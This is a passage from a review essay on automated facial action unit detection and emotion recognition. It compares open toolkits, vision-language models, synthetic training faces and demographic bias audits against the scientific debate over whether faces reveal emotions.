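where reliability has its statistical meaning, the share of variation in a measure that is not random error. With reliabilities of 0.8 for facial coding and 0.7 for people's reports, the correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. Raising it to 0.70 would require reliabilities of about 0.43 for both measures, so that more than half the variation in each was noise. Trained coders usually do much better than that.

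The co-occurrence figures could also be low because some participants never felt the intended emotion. If a sad film saddened only 60% of its viewers, and 13% of all viewers made the predicted face, the rate among those who felt sad could be as high as 22%. Display rules might explain more of the gap, but Barrett and colleagues think expressions vary too much for such explanations to be enough.

The most important missing number is how often people make these expressions without feeling the emotion. Suppose people are angry one-tenth of the time and make a complete anger expression in 13% of those moments. If they also make it in 1% of other moments, people making the expression are angry 59% of the time. If they make it in 5% of other moments, the figure is 22%. A rare expression can be a useful sign when it occurs, so low reliability alone doesn't show that faces are uninformative. Studies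 that reported false positives would help settle this more than another estimate of the 13%.

### Ekman's survey of emotion researchers

Ekman found in *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About*, a survey published in January 2016, that emotion researchers had not abandoned universal expressions, although Barrett's position may give that impression. In June 2014, he emailed 248 scientists who used quantitative methods, and 60% replied. Most qualified because they had published in leading journals or worked for the journal *Emotion*. James Russell, a well-known critic of Ekman's theory, checked the selection and the questions for bias.

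Of the respondents to Ekman's survey, 88% thought there was compelling evidence that some aspect of emotion is universal, and 80% thought there was such evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. In their own work, 49% treated emotions as discrete, with both biological and social influences, 11% treated them as constructed to fit current conditions, and 30% used both approaches. Ekman asked 74% of respondents which emotions were empirically established. Large majorities of this group named anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness, but fewer than half named surprise, which had the weakest link to its predicted facial expression in the later meta-analysis.

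The response rate leaves some doubt about the exact level of agreement. If everyone who didn't reply rejected universal signals, support would fall from 80% to 48%. That is unlikely. A comparison of 30 respondents with 30 non-respondents found no demographic differences, but it didn't compare their opinions. The survey also left out researchers who use qualitative methods, whose views may be quite different.

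A more serious limit is that the survey had no questions about how often an emotion produces its expression, or how often the expression occurs without the emotion. A scientist could believe that people everywhere tend to smile when happy and still think that a smile is weak evidence of happiness. The question about signals also combined the face with the voice. And the survey took place five years before the 2019 review, so it can't show what researchers thought of the evidence in that review.

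### Why perfect movement detection would not settle the dispute

Better detection would improve inferences about emotion, but only up to a limit. In the scowl example, a program that catches 80% of scowls and wrongly reports one in 10% of the moments without a scowl would report a scowl in 31% of angry moments and 17% of others. If one moment in ten is angry, 17% of its reports would come from angry moments. A perfect detector would raise that to 25%. The remaining errors would come from people who were scowling but weren't angry.

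Even a perfect detector couldn't show which theory is right, because all three allow for the same movements. If it recorded a smile on someone who reported being angry, Ekman could attribute the smile to a display rule, Barrett to the situation and Fridlund to the smiler's intentions. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to vary the audience, the situation and the strength of the emotion separately. They would also need a measure of emotion that doesn't depend on the face. Studies that compare software with people's own reports have such a measure, but people can misjudge their feelings or struggle to put them into words.

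Software could still help with such research. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording people in many everyday situations, along with their voices, posture, bodily changes and accounts of what they felt, which would produce too much video to code by hand. The recordings could also supply the missing false positive rates and show whether each person has consistent habits. If someone always presses their lips together when annoyed, a program trained on recordings of that person might easily detect their annoyance, even if the movement meant little in other people. The reviewers think it is premature to use the technology to infer what people feel.

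*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) goes further, arguing that no improvement in measurement could make a machine the final authority on what an emotion means. Inoshita defines that meaning as the spread of labels that a population of observers would assign to the emotion. If 60% of observers would call a face angry and 40% would call it focused, asking more observers would make those percentages more precise but wouldn't remove the disagreement. Neither would a program that answered "angry" with high confidence. Inoshita adds the premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover, and concludes that the final interpretation belongs to the person who has the emotion.

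The statistical point is sound, but it concerns how observers interpret an emotion, which may differ from what the person feels. Observers could disagree about a face even if the person's feeling were clear, or all agree and be wrong, as might happen with the smiling employee. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the added premise and on the reasonable assumption that people usually know more about their own situation than observers do.

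### The European Union's AI Act

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their main shortcomings, the same three that Barrett and colleagues named in 2019. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Its definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Software that only records action units therefore appears to fall outside the ban, but a school that used the same output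 to decide which pupils were angry would fall under it.

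## Whether wider training and general-purpose models close the gap

Even software that only records action units must record them correctly in schools, clinics and homes that look very different from the laboratories that produced its training data. Optimists blame its failures on a lack of variety in that data, since most of the labelled video shows a few hundred people in a handful of rooms. If they are right, larger and more varied collections should largely fix the problem. Sceptics reply that some causes of failure would remain however much data researchers collected.

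Wider training can probably close the gap caused by differences in appearance. When footage comes from many rooms, accidental cues such as a particular camera angle become unreliable, so the detector has to depend more on the face. But the best threshold for detecting an action depends on how often that action occurs in the new recording, which can't be learned from extra training data.

More data doesn't settle disagreements between coding teams either. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new open toolkit, follows the usual practice of counting a movement in DISFA as present only from grade B. The original BP4D coding starts at grade A, so a trace of a smile counts as present in BP4D but absent in DISFA. A detector trained on both can match both sets of labels only by learning which collection a frame comes from, which is useless on new footage.

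### How the open toolkits are built

Researchers can download a free detector instead of training one. The table lists six toolkits and the collections that supplied their action unit labels, as Wu and colleagues describe them.

| Toolkit | How it scores a face | Units | Sources of action unit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | Edge patterns and landmarks, with a linear classifier for each unit | 18 | BP4D, DISFA, CK+, UNBC, SEMAINE, Bosphorus, two competition sets |
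| Py-Feat | Edge patterns, with decision trees for each unit | 20 | BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA, CK+, UNBC, EmotioNet |
| LibreFace | Small neural network that imitates a larger one | 17 | BP4D, DISFA |
| LibreFace 2.0 | As LibreFace | 17 | BP4D, DISFA, synthetic faces |
| OpenFace 3.0 | One neural network for several tasks | 8 | BP4D, DISFA |
| OpenAHBU | Choice of eight neural networks | 18 | BP4D, DISFA, CK+, RAF-AU, CASME2, AFFW-AU |

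OpenFace 2.0 and Py-Feat rely on features that engineers chose, such as the directions of edges in small patches of the image, while the others learn their own. LibreFace's developers, for example, first trained a large network to fill in hidden patches of photographs that had no action unit labels, then trained it on labelled frames. They also taught a much smaller network to reproduce the larger one's internal features so that the toolkit would run quickly.

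LibreFace and OpenFace 3.0 were trained on more face images than OpenFace 2.0 but on fewer datasets with action unit labels. Commercial programs such as FaceReader and Affectiva's AFFDEX are trained on private data, so outsiders can't check how varied the data is.

Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OPENFACE 3.0*, tested whether training on other kinds of labels improves action unit detection. Their network locates facial landmarks, detects action units, estimates gaze direction and classifies emotion. When trained on action units alone, it had an F1 of 0.56 on DISFA and 0.57 on BP4D. Adding gaze and emotion to the training raised these scores to 0.60 and 0.62, though a version that weighted the tasks differently scored 0.59 on both.

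This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that film clips labelled only for emotion helped a detector transfer from BP4D to DISFA. But all of OpenFace 3.0's action unit labels came from those two datasets, so its published scores don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar recordings.

### OpenAHBU and its six collections

OpenAHBU, from November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to solve the problem with mixed data. Its four less familiar sources differ widely. CK+ contains expressions that people posed on instruction, and RAF-AU contains photographs from the internet. CASME2 contains brief, faint movements that people made while trying to keep their faces still. AFFW-AU contains frames from YouTube videos that were labelled with the help of software, so a score on it partly measures agreement with that software.

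Wu and colleagues trained on part of each collection and tested on the rest. They also ran the five older toolkits on the same test frames, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The table gives the average F1, and a dagger marks collections that supplied action unit labels for that toolkit.

| Test collection | OpenFace 2.0 | Py-Feat | LibreFace | LibreFace 2.0 | OpenFace 3.0 | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
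| BP4D | 0.70† | 0.53† | 0.61† | 0.67† | 0.28† | 0.67† |
| DISFA | 0.48† | 0.57† | 0.58† | 0.34† | 0.73† | 0.74† |
| CK+ | 0.23† | 0.25† | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30† |
| RAF-AU | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.77† |
| CASME2 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32† |
| AFFW-AU | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.53† |

OpenAHBU has the highest average, 0.55 against 0.40 for the next best toolkit, but differences in training data explain much of its lead. On BP4D and DISFA, which every toolkit trained on, the best other toolkit did about equally well. On the three collections that only OpenAHBU trained on, it led by 0.19, 0.05 and 0.13.

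Those leads are approximate because each toolkit's average covers only the units it can detect. On the eight units that OpenFace 3.0 detects, all of which coders scored in RAF-AU, OpenAHBU averages 0.78 and OpenFace 3.0 averages 0.58. On the seven of those units that AFFW-AU includes, the averages are 0.60 and 0.40. Both gaps are 0.20, about what a detector loses when tested on unfamiliar datasets, so OpenAHBU's advantage could come almost entirely from having trained on other frames from the same sources.

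The comparison therefore shows that one detector can work on six very different kinds of recording, but not how well OpenAHBU would do on a seventh collection. OpenAHBU's best network, MAE-Face, scored 0.674 on BP4D after training on all six collections, the same as its developers had reported for training on BP4D alone. On DISFA its score rose from 0.708 to 0.735, but the two figures may come from different test groups, which alone could produce a gap of that size.

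Developers could reasonably keep adding collections until most new footage resembles something in the training data, but this may not be enough. The detector that Hinduja and colleagues trained on four collections did no better on conversations than a rule that flags every frame. Wu and colleagues have released their training code, so other researchers could hold out one of the six collections, add the other five to the training data one at a time, and see whether accuracy on the held-out collection rises with each addition.

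Researchers with a particular study in mind would probably gain more from labelling some of its footage and adding it to the training data than from switching toolkits.

### What larger networks and more frames add

Larger networks have not helped much. Wu and colleagues trained eight detectors on the pooled data and tested them on the combined test frames, about four-fifths of which came from AFFW-AU. The smallest, with 23 million parameters, had an F1 of 0.607. MAE-Face, with 86 million, had 0.634, and the largest, with 309 million, had 0.622. During training, the largest network got worse at detecting some action units while still improving at others.

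Training on more faces does not guarantee better results either. MAE-Face was first trained on 2.17 million unlabelled face images. FMAE, a network of the same size, started from nine million and scored slightly lower (0.625), though its training also differed in other ways. MAE-Face also reportedly achieved competitive results with only 1% of the available labelled frames. Neighbouring frames of one person are nearly identical, so adding new people and settings would probably help far more than longer recordings of the same people in the same settings.

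On CASME2, one of the eight networks had an AUC of 0.96 for AU2 but an F1 of zero, because it didn't correctly flag any frames at the threshold of 0.5. Some of the network's training data came from CASME2, so training on a dataset doesn't guarantee that the threshold will work on it.

### Conflicting scores for the same toolkits

Hu and colleagues compared four of these toolkits on DISFA and BP4D. Some of their F1 scores differ greatly from those Wu and colleagues found a year later.

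| Toolkit | DISFA, Hu | DISFA, Wu | BP4D, Hu | BP4D, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Py-Feat | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LibreFace | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

OpenFace 3.0's results are the strangest. It detects only the eight units that researchers usually test on DISFA, so the public version may depend mainly on DISFA and do badly elsewhere. Its high score on DISFA could also be too high, because Wu and colleagues tested the released programs without retraining them, and some of the people in the test frames may have been in a toolkit's training data. The same overlap might explain OpenFace 2.0's score of 0.70 on BP4D.

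Whatever the cause, two teams' scores for the same program on the same collection differed by 0.31, so a difference of a few hundredths between toolkits is a poor reason to choose one over another.

### Synthetic faces

Collecting and coding new video is expensive, so some developers generate faces instead. For LibreFace 2.0, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to create 708 invented people of varied appearance. They then used LivePortrait to transfer movements from DISFA and BP4D videos to those faces. This produced more than 240,000 extra frames that nobody had to code by hand.

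The method adds new faces but no new behaviour, since every movement is copied from the two original collections. It also adds labelling errors wherever the transfer program reproduces a movement badly, because the generated face keeps the original label.

Wu and colleagues' retest found little sign that the synthetic faces helped with unfamiliar recordings. On the four collections that neither version of LibreFace had trained on, the average F1 fell from 0.30 with the first version to 0.25 with the second. LibreFace's intensity model, which was trained on DISFA, improved on that collection, where its ICC rose from 0.75 to 0.89, but not on BP4D, where it went from 0.55 to 0.54.

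This isn't a clean test of synthetic data, because the two versions may differ in other ways. The threshold may also have made the second version look less accurate than it is. An ICC of 0.89 on DISFA is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.34 on the same recordings. If the retest applied the cut-off of 0.5 to a rating that runs from 0 to 5, it would have counted every trace of a movement as present, while the DISFA labels required grade B. Developers could find out whether the synthetic frames help by training one network with and without them and testing both versions on the same unfamiliar footage. Synthetic faces might also make a detector fairer to groups that are rare in the real data, even if they don't raise its average score.

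### General-purpose models as coders

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, have the widest training, on huge numbers of pictures and documents. A user can ask such a model which action units a photograph shows. Researchers call this a zero-shot test if the model has not been trained specifically for the task.

*Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from OpenAHBU's, compared four general models with specialised detectors. The table gives the average F1.

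| Model | Training on action units | BP4D | DISFA | RAF-AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| InternVL | None | 0.307 | 0.413 | 0.434 |
| LLaVA-Next | None | 0.214 | 0.237 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 0.169 | 0.221 | 0.207 |
| JÂA-Net | Yes | 0.600 | 0.560 | – |
| FMAE | Yes | 0.671 | 0.701 | 0.632 |
| Norface | Yes | 0.693 | 0.670 | – |
| Facial-R1 | Yes | 0.674 | 0.731 | 0.702 |

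On BP4D, three of the general models scored much lower than the 0.48 that a rule gets by marking every unit as present. GPT-4o scored 0.595, almost as high as the 0.61 of the detector that Hinduja and colleagues trained on four other collections, one of them the closely related BP4D+. Norface scored 0.10 higher than GPT-4o, but it was trained on BP4D itself. GPT-4o's result is probably the best evidence that very broad training can replace some specialised training, although it comes from one team's test of one model.

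General models may also have different weaknesses from specialised detectors. On DISFA, the smaller GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.57 for AU4, the brow lowerer, but only 0.24 for AU12, the smile movement that specialised detectors code most accurately. A model that outputs only a list of action units also gives no score for each frame, so researchers can't calculate its AUC or adjust its threshold for a rare movement.

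Facial-R1 shows how much specific training can add. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL, the weakest model on BP4D, and first trained it on 300 worked examples. They then had it produce several answers for each image and rewarded the better ones. The reward combined the F1 score for the action units it named with points for the correct emotion and format. Finally, they used the improved model to generate more training examples and kept only those that matched the known labels.

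This raised the F1 on BP4D from 0.169 to 0.674. In a shorter experiment on DISFA, leaving the action units out of the reward lowered the F1 from 0.604 to 0.431. However, Facial-R1 was trained on images from BP4D, DISFA and RAF-AU, so its scores, like OpenAHBU's, measure performance on sources used in training.

Facial-R1's lead on DISFA is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues give Norface an average of 0.670 in their main comparison, but 0.727 where they list the action units individually. Facial-R1 is only 0.004 ahead of the second figure.

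### Emotion benchmarks and the effect of the test setup

More researchers have tested general models on emotion labels than on action units. The emotion tests are only indirect evidence about action units, because Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more for emotion recognition than for action unit detection on new datasets. However, the emotion tests do include newer and larger models.

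In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 20 general-purpose models to choose an emotion from a list for each of 11,072 face images from four collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 61.6% correct. Some much smaller open models were close behind, including InternVL3-8B with 60.6%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.2%. GPT-5 scored 23.2% and GPT-4o 22.9%.

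Zhang and colleagues explain that the two GPT models tended to answer "neutral" when an image was blurry. AffectNet has the same number of test images in each of its eight categories, so always answering "neutral" would be right 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 12.7% and GPT-5 13.3%.

Blurry images can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did far better on the same collections in the *Facial-R1* study by Wu and colleagues.

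| Model | Collection | *Facial-R1* study | 20-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RAF-DB | 62.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | AffectNet | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RAF-DB | 34.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AffectNet | 32.6% | 35.7% |

Each team got much worse results from one of the two models than the other team did. Differences in how they worded the question, supplied the images or extracted the answer may explain this. GPT-5's 23.2% is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognise expressions, and a second team still needs to confirm GPT-4o's 0.595 on BP4D. Anyone planning to code faces with a general model should first test the exact prompt and settings on footage that people have already coded.

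The better results suggest that general models are about as accurate as specialised ones on unfamiliar images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.0% on RAF-DB and 48.3% on AffectNet, close to the 76.2% and 47.6% that Georgiou and colleagues cite for a specialised model in cross-dataset tests. The commercial models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The August 2026 comparison

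*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised networks, small open vision-language models and FaceReader 10 on four collections of acted emotions. WSEFEP and ADFES provided still photographs of strong expressions, and RAVDESS and CREMA-D provided clips of actors speaking. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of the systems.

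| System | WSEFEP | ADFES | RAVDESS | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 96.2 | 98.7 | 36.8 | 14.9 |
| DAN, trained on AffectNet | 86.7 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 48.7 |
| DAN, trained on RAF-DB | 77.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| FaceLLM | 74.8 | 78.4 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 70.5 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 35.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 |

The best specialised network, DAN trained on AffectNet, beat every vision-language model on all four collections, even though the researchers reported each vision-language model's best result from five prompts. FaceLLM, the only vision-language model trained specifically on faces, was usually the strongest of them. Most of the others almost never recognised fear. The test included no leading commercial model, so it doesn't show that specialised networks beat general ones overall.

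FaceReader ranked first on the photographs but last on CREMA-D, where it scored below the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. A score that low may indicate a fault in the test. The researchers joined thousands of short clips into one long video for FaceReader and then matched its output to the clips by time, so a small timing error could have assigned many labels to the wrong clip. FaceReader's F1 for happiness, the easiest emotion, was 0.84 on RAVDESS but only 0.27 on CREMA-D, where every other system scored at least 0.62.

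Some of the fall is probably real, though. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite an earlier study in which FaceReader 8 labelled 97% of standardised pictures correctly but only 31% of film stills.

The two versions of DAN provide the clearest evidence on wider training because they share a design and differ mainly in their data. One was trained on AffectNet, which has about 288,000 training images, and the other on RAF-DB, which has about 12,000. The AffectNet version was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate on every collection. But the larger dataset barely reduced the drop in accuracy from the photographs to the clips of speech, which averaged about 35 points for both versions.

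## Accuracy across ages, sexes, skin tones and patient groups

Training on more varied recordings makes a detector less dependent on particular rooms and cameras, but faces also differ at rest. Upturned brows can look like AU1, a downturned mouth like AU15, and deep creases between the eyebrows like the furrow of AU4. Facial proportions also matter because many programs scale every face to the same distance between the eyes, so a long upper lip puts the mouth lower in the image than on most faces in the training data.

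Many of these features vary with age, sex, ancestry and illness, so errors about individuals can add up to a false difference between groups.

### Subtracting the resting face

The usual remedy is to measure each face against itself:

adjusted feature = feature in this frame − same feature in the resting face

Subtracting a person's resting face removes any crease or drooping lip corner that is there at rest. The hard part is finding the resting face. Researchers can film people with a relaxed expression first, but infants won't relax on request, and a lot of existing footage has no such shot. OpenFace 2.0 instead uses the median of each feature over the whole recording as the person's resting value.

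This works if the face is at rest for more than half the video. Suppose a feature that measures the height of the lip corners is 1 when a person is at rest and 3 when they smile.

| Share of video spent smiling | Median | Adjusted value at rest | Adjusted value in a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | −2 | 0 |

In the second video, the smile gets a value of 0 and the resting face gets −2, which a detector could misclassify as lip corners pulled down. Someone who smiled through most of a recording could therefore appear to smile less than someone who hardly smiled, and a constant frown would hide AU4 in the same way.

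Recordings like this aren't rare, since coders marked AU12 in 58% of BP4D+ frames. The problem may also explain why switching off OpenFace's adjustment improved its results on posed emotions but worsened them on AU1 in conversation.

A baseline can also erase a symptom. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement. *Exploring facial expressions and action unit domains for Parkinson detection* (Gomez, Morales and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard rating scale for the disease, on which the loss of expression is severe if the lips are parted most of the time when the mouth is at rest. A median baseline would treat those parted lips as the patient's neutral face and remove the sign that a neurologist looks for.

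### Infants

Infants have larger eyes and smaller jaws relative to their faces than adults do, and smoother skin with fewer furrows. *Infant AFAR* tested detectors on two collections of infant video that certified coders had labelled. MIAMI shows 43 four-month-olds with their mothers, who played with them, stopped responding for a while, then resumed playing. CLOCK shows 80 thirteen-month-olds watching soap bubbles and losing access to a toy.

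The table averages the results for AU4, AU6 and AU12. All the detectors except OpenFace used the same type of network.

| Training data | F1, MIAMI | AUC, MIAMI | F1, CLOCK | AUC, CLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other infants in the same collection | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Adults, then infants from both collections | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Infants in the other collection | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
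| 350 adults | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| OpenFace (adults) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that researchers should not use a detector on infants unless it was trained and tested on infants. That is sensible, but infant faces may not be the main difficulty. In the table, the detector trained on adults did about as well as the one trained on infants from the other collection. Much of its deficit could therefore come from unfamiliar recordings, as it does when researchers move a detector between two collections of adults. The comparison is imperfect because the adult training set included far more people and the two groups of infants were nine months apart in age. Researchers could separate the effects of infant faces and unfamiliar recordings by training on equal numbers of adults and infants, then testing on a third infant collection.

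OpenFace's result for AU4 (lowered brow) looks more like a problem with infant faces. Its agreement with the coders was slightly worse than chance on both collections. The published scores imply that on MIAMI it detected about 90% of the frames with a lowered brow but also flagged almost 60% of the frames without one. This could happen if an infant's resting brow resembled an adult's lowered brow.

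Of the 80 infants in CLOCK, 44 had craniofacial microsomia, a condition that makes the face asymmetrical, usually mildly. The published scores cover all 80 infants together, so they don't show whether asymmetry lowers accuracy.

*Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* tested a commercial program, Baby FaceReader 9, on 58 infants at home. The infants faced their mother, their father and a stranger for about two minutes each. Human coders labelled each moment as positive, negative or neutral, so the study tested whole expressions rather than separate action units.

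Single action units worked better than the program's built-in formula, which averages several units to estimate how positive or negative an expression is. AU12 alone separated positive moments from the rest with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the formula. Lowered brows alone separated negative moments from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the formula. This may be because the formula counts parted lips towards both positive and negative expressions. Two human coders agreed much better, with AUCs from 0.94 to 0.99.

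The program also failed to score 6% of the data at four months and 26% at eight months, when the infants turned their heads more. The face was out of human coders' view in less than 1% of the data. At eight months, the program failed to score 32% of neutral moments but only 13% of positive ones, and this difference alone would distort a study of development.

| Share of moments that were positive | 4 months | 8 months | Increase |
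|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 26% | 31% | 5 points |
| Only the data the program could score | 27% | 36% | 9 points |

Both rows use the human coders' labels, so even a program that never misjudged an expression would have nearly doubled the apparent increase in positive expressions because of which frames it lost.

### AFFDEX 2.0 by age, sex and ethnicity

*AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) reports action unit accuracy for many groups of people. The researchers work for Smart Eye, which develops the program, so this is a developer's own test. They collected about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements, and trained coders marked the action units. They used 40,900 videos for training and 8,200 for testing. The table gives the face tracker's success rate and the average AUC for detecting action units.

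| Group | Face tracking | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 69% | 0.84 |
| 18–24 | 98% | 0.89 |
| 25–34 | 97% | 0.87 |
| 35–44 | 97% | 0.86 |
| 45–54 | 96% | 0.85 |
| 55–64 | 94% | 0.87 |
| 65 and over | 92% | 0.71 |
| Female | 96% | 0.88 |
| Male | 93% | 0.87 |
| African | 94% | 0.86 |
| Caucasian | 96% | 0.87 |
| East Asian | 96% | 0.87 |
| Latin | 99% | 0.85 |
| South Asian | 98% | 0.84 |
| With glasses | 96% | 0.89 |
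| Without glasses | 94% | 0.85 |

Differences by sex and ethnicity are small, as Girard and colleagues also found in their much smaller 2015 study. The previous version of AFFDEX had an AUC of 0.77 for African faces and 0.83 for Caucasian ones, a gap the new version nearly closed. The score for people over 65 is notably low. This can't be merely because older people moved their faces less often, since AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. Wrinkles, fainter movements or a shortage of older people in the training data could be responsible.

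Bishay and colleagues don't give the number of people in each group, so chance may also have played a part. The previous version also did worst on the over-65s, but it was tested on the same videos, so a few unusual people could have lowered both scores.

The program did better on people who wore glasses, even though glasses cover part of the face. The wearers probably differed from the others in some other way, such as their age or how they were lit. A gap of four points between two groups therefore doesn't show that the feature defining the groups caused it.

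Groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates, because raising all of a group's scores by the same amount doesn't change its AUC. Bishay and colleagues set one threshold for each action unit, chosen to give 2% false alarms across all their validation videos. Suppose two groups both have an AUC of 0.87 and show a movement in 5% of frames, but permanent facial features raise every score in group B by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves and the threshold gives 2% false alarms in group A, the results are as follows.

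| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Movements caught | 32% | 52% |
| False alarms | 2% | 6% |
| Frames flagged | 3.5% | 8.3% |

Group B appears to make the movement more than twice as often as group A, although there is no real difference. To show that a program treats groups equally, a developer therefore needs to report misses and false alarms at the threshold customers use.

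### Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move their faces less, as studies that didn't rely on software have shown. Gomez and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which researchers rated the faces of 19 patients and 25 healthy people by hand, partly with FACS. The patients showed less spontaneous expression in every situation. In a 2017 study of eight patients, also coded by hand, those with more severe symptoms made fewer, shorter and weaker movements.

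Most of the software in this area is instead designed to tell patients from healthy people. Gomez and colleagues filmed 30 patients and 24 healthy people making expressions on request. A network trained for general face analysis classified 78.4% of them correctly. Further training on action units raised this to 87.3%, so features learned for action units carry information about the disease. Another team had earlier reported 95.6% accuracy using OpenFace's action unit scores in a study of about 600 people, 61 of them patients.

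Neither result shows that the software measures patients' movements correctly. A detector that misses faint movements could separate the groups better than an accurate one, because it would exaggerate the patients' stillness. Suppose healthy people smile in 20% of frames and half of those smiles are faint, while patients smile in 15% of frames and four-fifths are faint. A detector that catches 90% of clear smiles and 40% of faint ones, with no false alarms, would find smiles in 13% of healthy people's frames and 7.5% of patients' frames, widening the gap from 5 to 5.5 percentage points.

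| | Healthy people | Patients | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual smiling | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Detected smiling | 13% | 7.5% | 42% |

This error would do little harm in diagnosis, but it could be serious in a drug trial that used smiling as an outcome, because a treatment that made smiles slightly stronger but no more frequent would appear to increase their number. Researchers could test for the error directly by comparing automatic coding with hand coding, since certified coders can agree well on the faces of people with the disease.

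### Skin tone and race in three audits of emotion labels

Three independent audits from 2025 tested whether programs identify emotions equally well in different groups, but none tested action units. A program could detect a facial movement equally well in everyone and still assign the wrong emotion to it more often in one group, perhaps because the people who labelled the training images had the same bias.

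*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) tested two networks on FairFace, a large photograph collection in which observers labelled each person's apparent race. Khan and Stinson examined 2,650 of the images by eye. The table shows how many of the faces the networks labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or neutral.

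| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% |

By this test, more than half of the negative labels on White faces and 89% of those on Indian faces were wrong. The differences from White faces were statistically significant except for smiling Latino faces. For Middle Eastern faces, the neutral share was also significantly higher (51%), but the smiling share was not.

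These percentages depend on how often each group smiles in the photographs, as well as on how often a network mislabels a smile. Suppose a network gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 60% of frowning faces, whatever the person's race. If 700 of 1,000 faces in one group are smiling and the rest are frowning, 70 of the 250 negative labels, or 28%, will be on smiling faces. If 800 of 1,000 are smiling in another group, it will be 80 of 200, or 40%. The second group's percentage is higher even though the network mislabels smiles equally often in both. The real gaps may well reflect bias, and comparing the share of smiling faces in each group that received a negative label would show whether they do.

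Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, looked at skin tone in AffectNet photographs and found how much the answer depends on the way researchers measure it. One common measure, the individual typology angle, comes from the colour of the skin in the image:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

where L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is yellowness. They classed skin as light above 55°, medium from 30° to 55° and dark below 30°. Someone with L = 65 and b = 20 has an angle of 37° and falls into the medium group. If dimmer light lowered L to 60 and left b unchanged, the angle would drop to 27° and the same person would move into the dark group.

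With this measure, a small network's F1 differed by 0.05 between the best and worst groups, compared with 0.08 for an alternative that accounts for hue as well as lightness. Cabanas and colleagues think the second measure sorts people more accurately and so reveals a difference that the first one misses. They may be right, but the second measure put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in the dark group, or about six or seven per emotion. At an accuracy near 40%, the margin of error for 52 images is about 13 percentage points. Neither gap is therefore good evidence of a difference, and the audit mainly shows that AffectNet contains too few dark-skinned people to test for one.

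Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained seven networks on four photograph collections with about 405,000 training images in all. They used software to estimate each person's age, sex and race, so some people are probably in the wrong group. For each emotion, they measured how far recall differed between groups. The average difference over the emotions was 12 to 15 points for race, 4 to 8 for sex and 2 to 5 for age, depending on the network.

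Only 1% of the faces in the audit were over 54 and 0.3% were under 16, so it mostly compared people aged 16 to 32 with people aged 33 to 53. It can't show whether the networks work on pensioners or children, so its low figure for age doesn't necessarily contradict AFFDEX's poor results on older people.

ViT, the most accurate of the five general-purpose networks, also had the highest overall bias score. However, the score is an imperfect guide to bias because some of the four fairness measures it combines count real differences between groups as bias.

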